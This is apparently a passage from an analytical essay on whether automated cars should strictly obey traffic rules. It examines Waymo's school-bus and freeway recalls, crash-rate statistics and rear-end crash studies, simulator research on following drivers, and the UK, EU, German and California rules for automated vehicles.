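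The recalled behaviour probably does not explain every violation. Education Week (2026) reports nine passes in Atlanta since May 2025. If the first happened in May, it came three months before the release that Waymo blames. The Austin school district (Austin ISD) in Texas counted 19 passes since the start of the school year, or about 1.5 a week. Five of these came after Waymo wrote on 5 November that updates were in place, but some of those five cars may not have received the update yet, since the rollout lasted until 17 November.

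Neither city's count shows how likely a Waymo is to illegally pass a stopped school bus when it encounters one. Nineteen passes in Austin would be a failure rate of 1.9% if Waymos met 1,000 stopped buses during that time, but 0.019% if they met 100,000. NHTSA's *Information Request ID PE25013-1* (2025) asks Waymo how many times each car has encountered a stopped school bus, which is needed to calculate the rate. It also asks for the predicted paths of other road users in each incident, which could show whether the prediction error Waymo describes occurred.

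### A wrong answer from Michigan

One of the later passes had an entirely different cause. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), a federal agency that investigates transport accidents, gives a preliminary account of it in *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026).

On the morning of 12 January 2026, a school bus stopped on East Oltorf Street in Austin with its red lights flashing and its two stop arms out. The road has no central divider, so traffic in both directions had to stop. An empty Waymo coming the other way was the first vehicle to stop. Its software then sent the question "is this a school bus with active signals?" to remote assistance staff, who advise the cars. An agent in Novi, Michigan, answered "No", and the Waymo drove past the bus while the stop arms were still out.

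The car had stopped as the law requires and would presumably have stayed there if the agent had answered correctly. The immediate cause was the agent's mistake, so this was not a copied violation, nor was it clearly a learning failure. The NTSB has not yet explained the mistake, and the agent may have had a poor view of the bus. Waymo also chose to let the car proceed after a single answer. It could instead require a second opinion whenever the car's sensors detect flashing lights or a stop arm, although some cars would then wait longer than necessary behind vehicles that only look like school buses.

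The recall remedy changed how the software weighs two duties, so it could not have prevented this pass, which depended on a person's answer to a question. A violation after the recall therefore does not prove that the remedy failed at its purpose.

Five other vehicles also passed the bus. Three went by in the lane next to it, one overtook the waiting Waymo, and one followed the Waymo through. The human drivers at this stop behaved no better than the automated car, and some behaved worse because they never stopped. One stop isn't enough to compare the two in general, and the NTSB investigated this one because a Waymo was involved.

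The violations continued into the spring. Talk1370's *NTSB investigating another event involving a Waymo vehicle* (2026) describes another pass in Austin on 25 March. On 9 November 2026, NHTSA opened a recall query covering 2,895 vehicles to assess whether the recall remedy was adequate. The Straits Times' *US opens probe into Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations* (2026) reports that most of the incidents happened after Waymo finished installing the fix.

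Waymo replied that it had made significant improvements and had received no citations since March 2026. The lack of citations is encouraging, but schools were closed for part of that period, and some illegal passes may have gone unnoticed. Austin's bus drivers had reported none of the earlier violations. FOX 7 Austin's *Waymo's self-driving vehicles pass Austin ISD school buses at least 20 times* reports that the district found them only when the Atlanta incident prompted it to review video from its stop-arm cameras. A district without such cameras might record no violations even if some had occurred.

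### Closed lanes and police hand signals

Waymo has also had trouble with temporary rules. It recalled 3,871 systems in June 2026, according to NHTSA's *Software May Allow Vehicle to Enter and Drive In Freeway Construction Zones* (2026). It filed two more recalls in November, which covered 4,488 vehicles, the whole driverless fleet, according to Rivers's *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (2026).

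| Recall | Vehicles or systems | Behaviour | Reported collisions |
|---|---|---|---|
| December 2025 | 3,067 | Driving on before a school bus withdrew its stop signals | none |
| June 2026 | 3,871 | Entering closed construction zones on freeways | – |
| November 2026 | 4,488 | Entering closed freeway lanes and continuing in them | none |
| November 2026 | 4,488 | Not staying stopped for an officer's hand signals | at least one |

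Just before the November recalls, the California Department of Motor Vehicles barred Waymo from the state's freeways. Engadget's *Waymo recalls robotaxis after they drove into closed freeway lanes* reports that three cars had entered closed construction zones in Burlingame on separate occasions. Another car tried to get around a California Highway Patrol car that was holding back traffic. Waymo then stopped driving on freeways nationwide and was still working on a remedy in late November.

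Human drivers rarely enter a closed freeway lane by choice, so Waymo's cars are unlikely to have copied these violations from them. A failure to learn is more plausible, because closed lanes are uncommon and their cones and barriers differ from site to site. More speculatively, Waymo wants its cars to go around obstructions such as delivery trucks, and a car that has become good at this may also try to pass a row of cones or a slow patrol car. Assertive driving would then have contributed to the violations, but Waymo has not said that it did.

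The recall for hand signals followed a collision, and Waymo finished updating its cars for it on 6 November. According to The Straits Times' *Waymo recalls self-driving cars over closed freeway lanes, manual traffic control*, the car had followed an officer's directions, but something then briefly hid the officer from view. A human driver would normally remember the instruction. The Tesla in Belgium had a similar fault when its screen went back to 50 km/h soon after a 30 km/h sign. In both cases the car apparently registered the rule and then failed to keep applying it. Training on better-behaved drivers would not correct this fault.

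### Waymo's crash rate

Despite these violations, Waymo reports far fewer serious crashes than human drivers have. Bindley cites the company's figure of 91% fewer crashes involving a serious injury or worse, alongside a total of 100 million driverless miles in San Francisco, Los Angeles, Austin, Phoenix and Atlanta. Waymo also claims a more than ten-fold reduction, which is consistent with the 91% figure.

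Both claims come from Waymo, which has an obvious interest in them, and neither comes with a confidence interval or the number of crashes behind it. That number matters because serious crashes are rare. Two invented examples show how much the uncertainty can differ for the same headline figure:

| Waymo's crashes | Crashes expected of human drivers | Reduction | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|
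| 3 | 33 | 91% | 73% to 98% |
| 30 | 333 | 91% | 87% to 94% |

Chance alone is unlikely to explain so large a difference, even with only three crashes. A more serious concern is which human drivers Waymo is compared with. Waymo drives mainly on city streets that it has mapped, so the fair comparison is with people driving on the same streets at the same times of day. A national average would include motorways, which have fewer crashes per mile, and country roads, where crashes are more often fatal. Waymo says it uses "statistically comparable human benchmarks", but outsiders would need the crash reports and the mileage on each type of road to check how comparable they are.

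Serious injuries are a better basis for comparing Waymo with human drivers than all crashes, because they seldom go unrecorded for either group. Many drivers never report a scraped bumper, while federal rules require Waymo to report far more of its minor collisions, so a comparison of all crashes would make Waymo look worse than it is. A count of every crash involving a Waymo also includes those where someone else was at fault, such as when another driver rear-ends it.

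The figures also combine miles driven with old and new software. Waymo passed 100 million miles in July 2025, according to NHTSA, about a month after the first reports that its cars had become more assertive. Most of those miles were therefore driven with the older, more deferential software, and a low crash rate over them is weak evidence about the safety of the new driving style. Waymo had driven more than 200 million miles by August 2026, so it could compare the crash rate over the second hundred million with the rate over the first. A lower rate would support Margines's claim that assertiveness has made the cars safer, although new cities and freeway driving would complicate the comparison.

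### Why fewer crashes may not be due to keeping the rules

Obeying the traffic code is only one possible reason for Waymo's low crash rate. Unlike a human driver, a Waymo doesn't get tired or look at a phone, and it combines cameras with radar and lidar, which measures distances with laser light. It may also drive more slowly than people do, even where the speed limit would let it go faster.

These causes overlap, which makes it hard to give each its share. Suppose that, of 100 crashes by human drivers, 60 would not have happened if the driver had been paying attention, and 45 would not have happened if the driver had obeyed the speed limit, stop signs and other rules of movement. Suppose also that 35 of the crashes belong to both groups, such as one in which a driver looks at a phone and misses a stop sign:

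| Car | Crashes avoided |
|---|---|
| Attentive, but breaks the rules as people do | 60 |
| Keeps the rules, but is as inattentive as people are | 45 |
| Attentive and keeps the rules | 70 |

The third car avoids 70 crashes, because the 35 in both groups count only once. Compared with the first car, keeping the rules prevents only 10 more crashes. Compared with the second car, attention prevents 25 more, which leaves 45 credited to the rules. The total is 70 either way, so it can't show which way of dividing the credit is right.

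The traffic code also has rules about the driver's condition, such as bans on drunk driving and phone use. An automated car complies with these because it has no driver to get drunk or distracted. If this accounts for much of its lower crash rate, an automated car could roll through stop signs as often as people do and still crash much less.

A car that obeys the law can still crash. Education Week reports that in January 2026, a Waymo hit a child near a primary school in Santa Monica after she ran into the street from behind a double-parked SUV. Even if the car was within the speed limit, it may have been going too fast for a street with children and a crossing guard.

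Waymo's results don't apply to other robotaxis. Tesla relies on cameras alone, as Axios notes, so its cars could obey the same rules as well as Waymo's do and still have a very different crash rate.

Waymo could isolate the effect of a rule by running two versions of its software on the same streets, with only one version following the rule. For example, only one might wait for a pedestrian to leave the crosswalk completely. Serious crashes would be too rare to show quickly which version was safer. If one version had three and the other six over the same distance, a split at least that uneven would occur about half the time even if both were equally safe. Near-crashes and hard braking happen much more often, so Waymo could detect a difference in them sooner, but this would help only if they are a good guide to the crashes that injure people.

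## How other road users respond to cars that keep strictly to the rules

In 2015, when test cars from Google's self-driving project (later Waymo) had a series of minor crashes in Mountain View, California, the idea spread that a car making a full stop can surprise the driver behind, who then runs into it.

Insurance Journal's *Driverless Car Accidents Pile Up As They Obey Laws* (2015), a reprint of a Bloomberg report, gives the cars' crash rate as twice that of human drivers and attributes this to their constant obedience to the law. But the incidents it describes don't fit this explanation well. On 2 November 2015, a Google car stopped fully at a red light before turning right, then crept forward to get a better view. The car behind had also stopped, but then rolled forward and hit the Google car at 4 mph. The full stop therefore can't have surprised its driver, who may have expected the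 Google car to complete its turn once it had started to move. A driver waiting to turn right also has to watch for traffic from the left, and can easily set off without checking that the car in front has gone.

A police officer once pulled over a Google car that was holding up traffic by driving at 24 mph in a 35 mph zone. The low speed was a precaution that the speed limit didn't require.

The Irish Times' *Crashes not the fault of the driverless car, says Google*, reprinted from the New York Times, describes another rear-end crash, in August 2015. A Google car slowed for a pedestrian at a crosswalk, and the employee supervising it then braked by hand. The car behind hit it, and the employee went to hospital with mild whiplash. Google said that if the employee had not intervened, its software might have braked less hard and gone closer to the crosswalk, giving the driver behind more room.

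The same report describes a Google car that couldn't get through a four-way stop in 2009 because it waited for the other drivers to stop completely, and they kept inching forward. The car's own obedience to the rule didn't cause the problem. Google later programmed its cars to inch forward at such junctions to show that they were about to go, which a car can still do after making a full stop.

Another explanation, from Brandon Schoettle of the University of Michigan, was that the cars reacted faster than people and so surprised the drivers behind them. For example, they would stop abruptly when they sensed a pedestrian near the edge of the pavement. A developer could make a car less hesitant or gentler in its braking without letting it break any traffic law.

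### Eleven crashes and two human crash rates

The claim that Google's cars crashed twice as often as human drivers comes from Schoettle and Sivak (2015), in *A Preliminary Analysis of Real-World Crashes Involving Self-Driving Vehicles*. They counted 11 crashes in about 1.2 million miles of automated driving, nearly all of it by Google. A human driver hit the automated car from behind in eight of the crashes, and the automated car was stopped or moving at 5 mph or less in eight. The automated car was not at fault in any of the 11.

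The automated cars had 11 crashes, or 9.1 per million miles, compared with 4.1 per million for human drivers. The 95% confidence intervals, 4.5 to 16.3 and 3.5 to 4.7, overlap slightly, so Schoettle and Sivak wrote that they couldn't rule out a true rate for the automated cars that was lower than the human rate. The Bloomberg report leaves this out. Still, chance is not a very good explanation for the difference. At the human rate, the cars would have had about five crashes on average over the same distance, and 11 or more only about 1% of the time.

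Differences in reporting are a better explanation. California required companies to report every crash of a test car, however minor, while Schoettle and Sivak estimated the human figure from police records, scaled up to allow for unreported crashes.

To deal with this problem, Google commissioned the Virginia Tech Transportation Institute's *Automated Vehicle Crash Rate Comparison Using Naturalistic Data*, which took its human baseline from the naturalistic driving study behind the rural Pennsylvania recordings. *Comparison of Automated Vehicle Struck-from-Behind Crash Rates with National Rates* (Goodall, 2021) summarises the results. Google's cars again had 11 crashes, or about 8.8 per million miles, but the human rate was now 20.2 because it included very minor crashes. Depending on the human baseline, the same number of crashes can therefore look like twice the human rate or less than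 half of it.

### How often other drivers hit automated cars from behind

Goodall applied the same approach to rear-end crashes alone. He reviewed 256 California crash reports from October 2014 to March 2020. In 73% of the crashes in automated mode, another vehicle had hit the automated car from behind. This happened 17.2 times per million miles (95% confidence interval 14.2 to 20.7), compared with 3.6 times (3.0 to 4.3) for human drivers in the same naturalistic study.

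Much of this nearly fivefold difference may come from where the cars drove. The volunteers' driving included motorways and country roads, while the automated cars were mostly in towns. In business and industrial areas, which resemble Waymo's test area around Mountain View, the rate for human drivers was 7.6, compared with Waymo's 10.4. Goodall mistakenly describes Waymo's rate as within the human confidence interval, which ends at 9.4. But Waymo's interval starts at 7.5, so the two intervals overlap and the difference could be small.

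Goodall also separated crashes in which the automated car was stopped from those in which it was moving. If strict stopping surprises other drivers, they should hit the car mostly while it is stopped, whereas hard braking should lead to more crashes while it is still moving. Across all companies, the rate for stopped cars was 8.9 crashes per million miles, about five times the human rate in business areas. The rate for moving cars was 8.4, not significantly different from the human rate in business or urban areas. Goodall concluded that if the cars' behaviour contributed to the crashes, the likely cause was when and where they stopped, not how hard they braked.

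The combined figures hide a large difference between companies. Waymo's cars were stopped in 37 of their 47 rear-end crashes, but those of Cruise, which tested mostly in central San Francisco, were stopped in only 20 of 67. Dividing each company's overall rate in these proportions, on the assumption that the other cars were moving, gives the following rates per million miles:

| Vehicles | Hit from behind while stopped | Hit from behind while moving |
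|---|---|---|
| Waymo | 8.2 | 2.2 |
| Human drivers, business and industrial areas | 1.8 | 6.5 |
| Cruise | 13.0 | 30.6 |
| Human drivers, urban areas | 0.0 | 6.9 |

Goodall's conclusion fits Waymo well. Other drivers hit its stopped cars much more often than they hit stopped human-driven cars, but they hit its moving cars less often. Most of Cruise's crashes happened while its cars were moving, so hard or unexpected braking remains a possible cause. The traffic in central San Francisco is another possible cause, because the human urban rates are based on only about five crashes and may not represent a city that dense.

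Even Waymo's pattern doesn't prove that other drivers didn't expect its cars to stop. A car that waits longer at each junction spends more time standing still per mile, which gives inattentive drivers more opportunities to hit it. Many of the automated cars were turning right when another car hit them, but Goodall had no figures for how often this happens to human drivers, or for crashes at stop signs. We therefore can't tell from the reports what effect a full stop has where most drivers roll through.

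A slight difference in reporting also remained. In the naturalistic study, motion sensors or the driver pressing a button flagged each event, so a very gentle bump could have gone unrecorded, whereas the companies had to report such bumps.

### Crashes serious enough for a police report

Later data on Waymo's driverless cars suggest the opposite. Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger (2026), in *Rise of the machines*, read the descriptions of 736 crashes involving automated cars from July 2021 to December 2024 and judged whether a reasonable person would have reported each one to the police. They considered 78% too minor to report. The automated car was stopped before the crash in 429 cases, and only 14% of those were possibly serious enough to report.

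They then compared the remaining crashes of driverless Waymos with police-reported crashes in the same cities, leaving out motorways. The rates are per million miles, for crashes between two vehicles:

| Role in a rear-end crash | Waymo crashes | Waymo rate | Human rate | Ratio (95% confidence interval) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hit the vehicle ahead | 2 | 0.04 | 0.43 | 0.09 (0.02–0.37) |
| Hit from behind | 13 | 0.26 | 0.43 | 0.60 (0.35–1.03) |

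Other drivers hit Waymos from behind 40% less often than they hit human-driven cars, although the confidence interval just includes no difference. Another driver hit the Waymo from behind in 13 of the 15 rear-end crashes involving Waymos, or 87%. For human drivers the share is half, since every such crash has one car in front and one behind. The Waymo share is high because Waymos hardly ever run into the car ahead, so it is not evidence that they provoke rear-end crashes.

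Teoh and colleagues' result doesn't contradict Goodall's, because they left out the light bumps that make up most of his data. Waymo's software had also changed, and the cars no longer had a supervising driver who might brake suddenly. Strict or cautious cars may receive light bumps more often than human drivers do without receiving serious ones more often.

Waymo may also look better in this comparison because of the streets it drove on. Nearly half of its reportable crashes happened where the limit was 25 mph or less, compared with 8% of human drivers' reportable crashes. If Waymo drove more of its miles on slow streets, the drivers behind it were slower too, and fewer of their collisions would have been hard enough to report. On the other hand, Teoh and colleagues counted every Waymo crash that people might have reported, but counted human drivers' crashes only if people did report them,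 which makes Waymo look worse.

The preprint *Where ADS Crashes Differ* (Jang, 2026) covers all companies that file federal crash reports. In rear-end crashes with a tow, an airbag deployment or an injury above a set severity, driverless cars hit the vehicle ahead 0.12 times for every time another vehicle hit them, compared with a ratio of 1 for human drivers. The driverless cars were stationary at impact in 52% of rear-end crashes, compared with 65% for human-driven cars.

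If unexpected stops were the main reason people hit driverless cars, those cars should have been stationary when hit more often than human-driven ones, but they were stationary less often. This counts against extending Goodall's explanation to more serious crashes. The finding does not support Jang's further inference that abrupt braking did not raise the rate at which other drivers hit the cars, because a driver who reacts too slowly to hard braking may well hit the car while it is still moving.

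### Following an automated car in a simulator

Crash reports don't record what the driver behind expected, so researchers have put people in driving simulators behind automated cars. In *Evaluation of the human interaction with automated vehicles on highways*, 36 people drove behind cars they knew to be either automated or human-driven, and the car ahead sometimes braked hard. There were ten crashes in 78 of these trials, six behind an automated car and four behind a human-driven one. If the two kinds of car were equally risky to follow and had the same number of trials, a split at least this uneven would occur about three times in four. The experiment therefore gives no real evidence that people are more likely to hit an automated car.

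Other experiments measured how closely people follow automated cars. Reddy, Hoogendoorn and Farah (2026), in *Calibration of car-following models of human driven vehicles interacting with automated vehicles*, had participants follow a car that either looked automated or did not, and that drove like an automated car or like a person. Drivers kept shorter time gaps behind automated cars and stopped closer to them in queues. At 30 mph, a gap half a second shorter leaves 6.7 metres less room. If people also follow automated cars more closely on real roads, an unexpected full stop by the car in front becomes more dangerous, even if it is no more surprising.

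Chen, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Automated-Truck Penetration Shapes Human Drivers' Car-Following Margins Near Motorway Ramps*, tested whether people drive differently as automated vehicles become more common. They recruited 63 drivers through a university and gave them a virtual-reality headset, a steering wheel and pedals. Each person drove up to four times, for about eight minutes each time, on a simulated motorway where automated trucks made up 20%, 40%, 60% or 80% of the other traffic.

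As the share of trucks rose from 20% to 80%, the time that drivers spent less than 1.5 seconds behind another vehicle fell from 28.5% to 18.1% of their following time. This looks as if the drivers had become more careful. In fact, they kept longer gaps behind trucks than behind cars throughout, and the time they spent behind trucks rose from 8% to 48%. A short calculation shows that this is enough to explain the change. Let c be the share of time at short gaps when following a car, and t the share when following a truck:

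0.92c + 0.08t = 28.5%

0.52c + 0.48t = 18.1%

Both equations hold if c is about 31% and t about 5%. The overall figure can therefore fall by more than ten percentage points even if no driver changes how they follow either kind of vehicle. Chen and colleagues' statistical analysis supports this, as they analysed cars and trucks separately and found no change in the gaps behind either.

The trucks were 15 metres long, so people may have hung back because of the trucks' size rather than their automation. The participants were also young, and had only a session of about an hour in which to form new habits. People typically underestimate distances by about a quarter in a virtual-reality headset, so the measured gaps are less reliable than the comparison between them.

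None of these experiments had the car ahead obey a rule that most drivers break. Researchers could adapt Reddy and colleagues' design to test this. The car ahead would either stop fully or roll through at 3 mph, and would look either automated or ordinary. Researchers could measure how late the driver behind brakes in each of the four cases.

Computer simulations are a poor substitute for studies with human participants. Rahmani and colleagues note that common simulators either replay recorded traffic or control the surrounding cars with simple rules. Replays exaggerate the danger of a full stop, because a car recorded following one that kept rolling can't react and will hit one that stops. Simple rules probably understate the danger, because the driver behind never looks away from the car ahead and always brakes in response.

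### Pedestrians and cyclists

A full stop is probably clearer to a pedestrian at the crosswalk than a rolling one. A car 4 metres away and moving at 3 mph reaches the crosswalk in about three seconds, and the pedestrian can't tell from its speed whether it is slowing to yield or will roll through. A stationary car could still move off, but the pedestrian has more time to notice.

Road users can often make eye contact with a human driver to settle who goes first. In The Irish Times' report, John Lee of the University of Wisconsin asked where the eyes are in an automated car. In a road trial described in Transport Topics' *It’s No Use Honking. The Robot at the Wheel Can’t Hear You*, Ford and the Virginia Tech Transportation Institute tested one possible replacement, light signals that would tell other road users what the car was going to do. They disguised a driver as a car seat so that the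 car looked driverless.

Inching forward at a four-way stop may suit drivers better than pedestrians, who could think the car won't wait for them.

There are too few crashes with pedestrians and cyclists to learn much from. In Teoh and colleagues' comparison, driverless Waymos had one reportable crash with a pedestrian, which works out to about a quarter of the human rate, and three with cyclists, slightly above the human rate. Both confidence intervals run from well below the human rate to well above it. A cyclist behind a car that stops unexpectedly has the same problem as a driver would, but three crashes are too few to show whether this happens often.

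Crash classification can also hide the benefit of stopping. If a car brakes for a pedestrian and is hit from behind, Teoh and colleagues reasonably count a rear-end crash and no pedestrian crash, since nobody on foot was hit. When a stop dents a bumper but prevents an injury to a pedestrian, the data therefore include only the rear-end crash.

### Stated preferences and actual driving

Surveys can measure whether people prefer automated cars to obey the law strictly or to drive as people do, but these preferences may not match how people behave around such cars. Raj Rajkumar's group at Carnegie Mellon decided that its automated car would keep to the speed limit. He told Bloomberg that nearly everyone on the highway overtakes a car that does so, and that he would too.

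In the hard-braking experiment, participants' stress was 70% higher when a human-driven car braked hard than when an automated one did, but they did not crash less often behind the automated cars. Everyone who hit an automated car blamed themselves, while half of those who hit a human-driven car blamed the other driver. If people trust that an automated car had a good reason to brake, they may say they approve of its driving and still follow too closely to stop in time.

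People's preferences may also depend on where they are in relation to the car. The same person may want a car to stop fully when they are waiting to cross in front of it, but to get moving when they are driving behind it. A survey with questions only about automated cars in general would not show this difference.

### When a full stop is the expected behaviour

A full stop is more likely to surprise the driver behind at a sign where most cars don't stop. At Hendrick's two signs, 82% of drivers stopped at the "appropriate" one and 37% at the "unnecessary" one. A driver who goes by experience would expect the car ahead to stop at the first sign and roll through the second, so an automated car that always stops would violate that expectation only at the second.

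Automated cars also change what people see. If a is the share of cars that always stop and h is the share of human drivers who stop, then the share of all cars that stop is:

a + (1 − a)h

With Hendrick's two figures for h, and assuming that human drivers don't change their habits, this gives:

| Share of cars that always stop | Cars stopping at the "unnecessary" sign | Cars stopping at the "appropriate" sign |
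|---|---|---|
| 0% | 37% | 82% |
| 10% | 43% | 84% |
| 20% | 50% | 86% |
| 40% | 62% | 89% |

At the unnecessary stop sign, stopping becomes more common than not stopping once slightly more than a fifth of cars always stop. Stopping is already more common at the appropriate sign, so a car that copies rolling stops there surprises people.

However, a careful driver leaves room for the car ahead to stop fully, even where only 37% of cars do, because a driver who wrongly expects it to roll through may hit it, while wrongly expecting a stop only loses a moment. The danger comes from drivers who are close behind or looking elsewhere. In the rural Pennsylvania recordings, drivers spent much of the last stretch before a junction looking along the crossing road.

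A visible mark on automated cars could change other drivers' expectations much faster than the growing number of such cars would. A driver who recognises the car ahead as one that always stops doesn't have to guess from what most cars do. But the mark helps only if the cars that carry it drive consistently. A Tesla looks the same whether its owner or FSD is driving, so the driver behind can't tell from its appearance whether it will stop.

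### Whether people adapt

Drivers in Mountain View seem to have changed their behaviour around Google's cars, which were easy to recognise. Schoettle told Government Technology that local drivers wanted to get in front of them, because an overly cautious car might stop unexpectedly. Drivers who do this avoid hitting the car from behind, but they may cut in too closely. This evidence is anecdotal, as is The Irish Times' account of a woman who photographed a Google car with her phone while driving. She said she didn't normally use her phone at the wheel, so a marked car can also distract people.

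Other drivers may also take advantage of a car that keeps its distance, even if they don't recognise it as automated. Bill Windsor, a safety expert at an insurance company, drove a Volvo whose cruise control left what is considered a safe gap to the car ahead. Drivers in the next lane often tried to squeeze into the gap. Each time one succeeds, a car that keeps a minimum gap has to slow down to restore it, which the driver behind may not expect.

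If people learned to expect automated cars to stop, rear-end crashes per mile should fall over time. Goodall found no clear trend in California, either overall or for Waymo and Cruise separately. People may still have learned, if the companies moved their tests into more difficult traffic at the same time.

Chen and colleagues cite earlier simulator studies in which drivers beside groups of automated vehicles travelling close together began to leave shorter gaps themselves. If people tend to copy the gaps they see, automated cars that keep longer ones might lead drivers to leave longer gaps too, but the studies did not test this.

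What people learn about automated cars can also go out of date, as it did for Marc Schreiber, the pedestrian who was used to Waymo's older software. Human driving habits change slowly, but a company can change how its whole fleet drives with one update, and the people around the cars may not know about it.

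## When the law lets an automated car depart from the code

None of the main laws on automated cars lists the expectations of the drivers behind as a reason for breaking the traffic code, for example by rolling through a stop sign. The laws differ much more on what a car may do when obeying the code would endanger somebody or leave the car stuck.

Two cases illustrate the differences. In the first, an automated car is at the front of a queue at a red light when an ambulance comes up behind it with its siren on. The car has no room to pull over, but it could make way by crossing the stop line and waiting at the side of the junction. In the second, the car reaches a stop sign at an empty junction and could save a couple of seconds by rolling through at 5 mph.

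### Obedience, care or both

Laws on automated cars combine two kinds of requirement, obedience to the traffic code and a general standard of care:

| Law | Obedience to the traffic code | Standard of care |
|---|---|---|
| Britain | Acceptably low risk of a violation | At least that of careful and competent drivers |
| UN Regulation 157 | Required | At least that of a competent and careful driver |
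| EU Regulation 2022/1426 | Required | No unreasonable risk compared with manual driving |
| Germany | Required | Avoid and reduce harm, with human life first |
| California | Required, except where safety makes a departure necessary | No unreasonable risk |
| US federal law | Not directly required | No unreasonable risk |

Under the UK's *Automated Vehicles Act 2024*, the government may authorise an automated car only if it can travel "safely" and "legally" without anyone monitoring it. The safety principles must aim for at least the level of "careful and competent human drivers". A car travels legally if its risk of committing a traffic infraction is acceptably low, though the Act doesn't give a figure for that risk. A car that drives as well as a good human must therefore still meet the legal requirement, but it doesn't have to obey the code perfectly.

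The Act is stricter once a car is on the road. The government can suspend or withdraw the authorisation without the company's consent after a single infraction, but it does not have to. A company whose car crossed a red light for an ambulance would depend on that discretion. These provisions are not yet in force, and the secondary legislation they need is due by the second half of 2027, according to the UK government's *Statement of Safety Principles Call for Evidence*.

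The UK government's consultation *Automated vehicles* (June 2026) contains ten draft safety principles. Under the first, automated cars should follow both traffic law and the Highway Code, which includes advice as well as law. Under the fifth, they should behave predictably. The draft doesn't rank these two principles, so it doesn't settle what a car should do when a lawful stop would surprise the driver behind.

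The tenth principle bears directly on copied violations. Where developers use data from human drivers, those drivers should be sufficiently representative of British drivers who are unimpaired, undistracted and "follow traffic rules". This condition is mainly about how to assess a car's safety, and it is unclear whether it also covers training data. If it does, developers could not train on data from all drivers. The data should also come from comparable circumstances. Meeting both conditions may be difficult, because recordings of law-abiding drivers may include too few empty junctions.

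The phrase "careful and competent" is also open to interpretation. The Law Commission of England and Wales and the Scottish Law Commission, which review the law for the government, had offered two alternatives: a driver who doesn't cause an at-fault accident, or a car that is safer overall than the average driver. A car that rolled through every stop sign could still meet the second standard if it crashed rarely enough.

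The UK government chose "careful and competent" driving as its standard and proposes to judge it by behaviour instead of crash counts, partly because Britain will have too few automated cars for meaningful statistics. It considers this a higher standard than the average driver, since the average includes people who are drunk or distracted. Respondents to its call for evidence listed obeying traffic law among the marks of careful driving. The Dutch vehicle authority is still working on its own definition, but has in mind a driver good enough to start training as a driving examiner. By either standard, a driver who habitually rolls through stop signs would probably not qualify.

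A draft UN regulation on automated driving uses nearly the same phrase and, if adopted, should take effect in early 2027. UN Regulation 157, which already applies to systems that keep a car in its lane, requires them to comply with local traffic rules. Its guidance also gives reaction times for a competent and careful driver, who takes 0.4 seconds to recognise a risk and another 0.75 seconds to start braking. At 60 km/h, the car covers about 19 metres before it begins to slow. This model describes a driver's reactions, not habits, so it does not support rolling stops.

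The EU's Implementing Regulation 2022/1426, on fully automated vehicles, likewise requires compliance with the traffic rules of the country where the car drives. It also gives an indicative limit of one death per ten million hours of operation, or one per 300 million miles at an average of 30 mph, but meeting that limit does not exempt a car from the traffic rules.

Under section 1e of Germany's Road Traffic Act, an automated car that can't continue lawfully must put itself in a state of minimal risk, typically by stopping safely. It then proposes a manoeuvre to a human technical supervisor, who can approve it remotely. This works for a car stuck behind a delivery van, but if the car is blocking an ambulance, there may not be time for the exchange. The German traffic code requires everyone to clear the way at once for a vehicle with blue lights and a siren, and drivers who cautiously cross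 a red light to do so are generally treated as justified.

In the United States, the states write traffic law, while the federal regulator, NHTSA, sets vehicle standards and can seek recalls. The California DMV explains that manufacturers must certify that a vehicle meets the federal standards before it goes on sale. Those standards mainly cover equipment such as brakes and lights. NHTSA can act against unlawful driving if it amounts to a safety defect, as it did before Tesla's rolling-stop recall, but it has to argue that the driving creates a crash risk, not just that it breaks the law.

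California's regulations contain the most explicit exception. The California DMV's *Article 3.8. Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles* requires a manufacturer to certify that its system is designed to obey the Vehicle Code and local ordinances, "except when necessary to enhance the safety" of the car's occupants or other road users. The exception presumably covers a patient inside the ambulance as a road user. Read literally, it does not cover somebody waiting at home for the ambulance, though it is hard to believe that the regulator meant to exclude them.

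Rolling stops would not fit the same exception, even if a developer argued that they prevent rear-end crashes. The evidence that full stops cause serious rear-end crashes is weak, and the car could lawfully reduce the risk by braking earlier and more gently, so the departure would not be necessary. The exception also does not cover saving a passenger's time.

### California's notices of noncompliance

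Until July 2026, California police had no way to cite a car without a driver for a moving violation. They can now issue a notice of autonomous vehicle noncompliance to the manufacturer. The California DMV regulations set out the procedure:

1. A police officer sees an apparent violation of the Vehicle Code or a local traffic ordinance and completes a form. It records the alleged violation, the time and place, the number plate and confirmation that the automated system was engaged.
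2. If the officer has stopped the car, they leave the notice with its registration and insurance papers, or may give it to a company representative at the scene. If there was no stop, the officer sends copies to the company and the DMV within 72 hours of the incident.
3. The company passes the notice or the related information to the DMV within 72 hours of receiving it. The limit is 24 hours if the officer asked for priority review because the driving appeared dangerous.
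4. The DMV may ask for more, including video, sensor data and the steering and braking commands the system issued.
5. If there is a problem, the DMV may restrict the company's permit, for example by limiting the number of cars, the roads or the hours. It may also suspend or revoke the permit.

The officer can also tell the car's remote operator that a notice is coming, according to the California DMV's *Notice of Autonomous Vehicle Noncompliance Reporting Requirements* (2026). DMV spokesperson Jonathan Groveman says in the Los Angeles Times' *Robotaxis that violate California rules of the road will soon be ticketed* that notices go to manufacturers because they are responsible for correcting the behaviour.

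Companies have some protection. Under section 38752 of the California Vehicle Code, a notice creates no presumption that the car is unsafe, and the manufacturer may contest it. The DMV normally gives 30 days' notice before a suspension. If it finds an imminent hazard, it can suspend immediately, and the company can then request a hearing, which must be held within 21 days of the request. The suspension stays in force in the meantime.

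A notice carries no fine or licence points. Jalopnik's *Police Can't Ticket Driverless Waymo For Illegal U-Turn* reports that the Teamsters union calls this unequal enforcement, because a human driver can get a ticket for the same act. Matthew Raifman of UC Berkeley made a more favourable comparison to power plants in Popular Science. Regulators license a plant to emit a certain amount of pollution and can suspend its permit if it emits more.

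Philip Koopman, an emeritus professor at Carnegie Mellon University who works on the safety of automated cars, thinks a record of violations matters more than a fine. He argues that a few hundred dollars means little to a large technology company, but the record lets the DMV act on patterns (Speedway Media, *Who Gets a Ticket When a Driverless Car Is Pulled Over?*, 2026).

A calculation with invented figures supports him. Suppose a robotaxi earns $30 an hour, and a rolling stop saves it two seconds. Each roll is then worth about 1.7 cents. If police catch one roll in 100,000 and the fine is $200, fines average 0.2 cents per roll. A company that cared only about money would therefore roll, although losing a permit would cost it far more than the fines.

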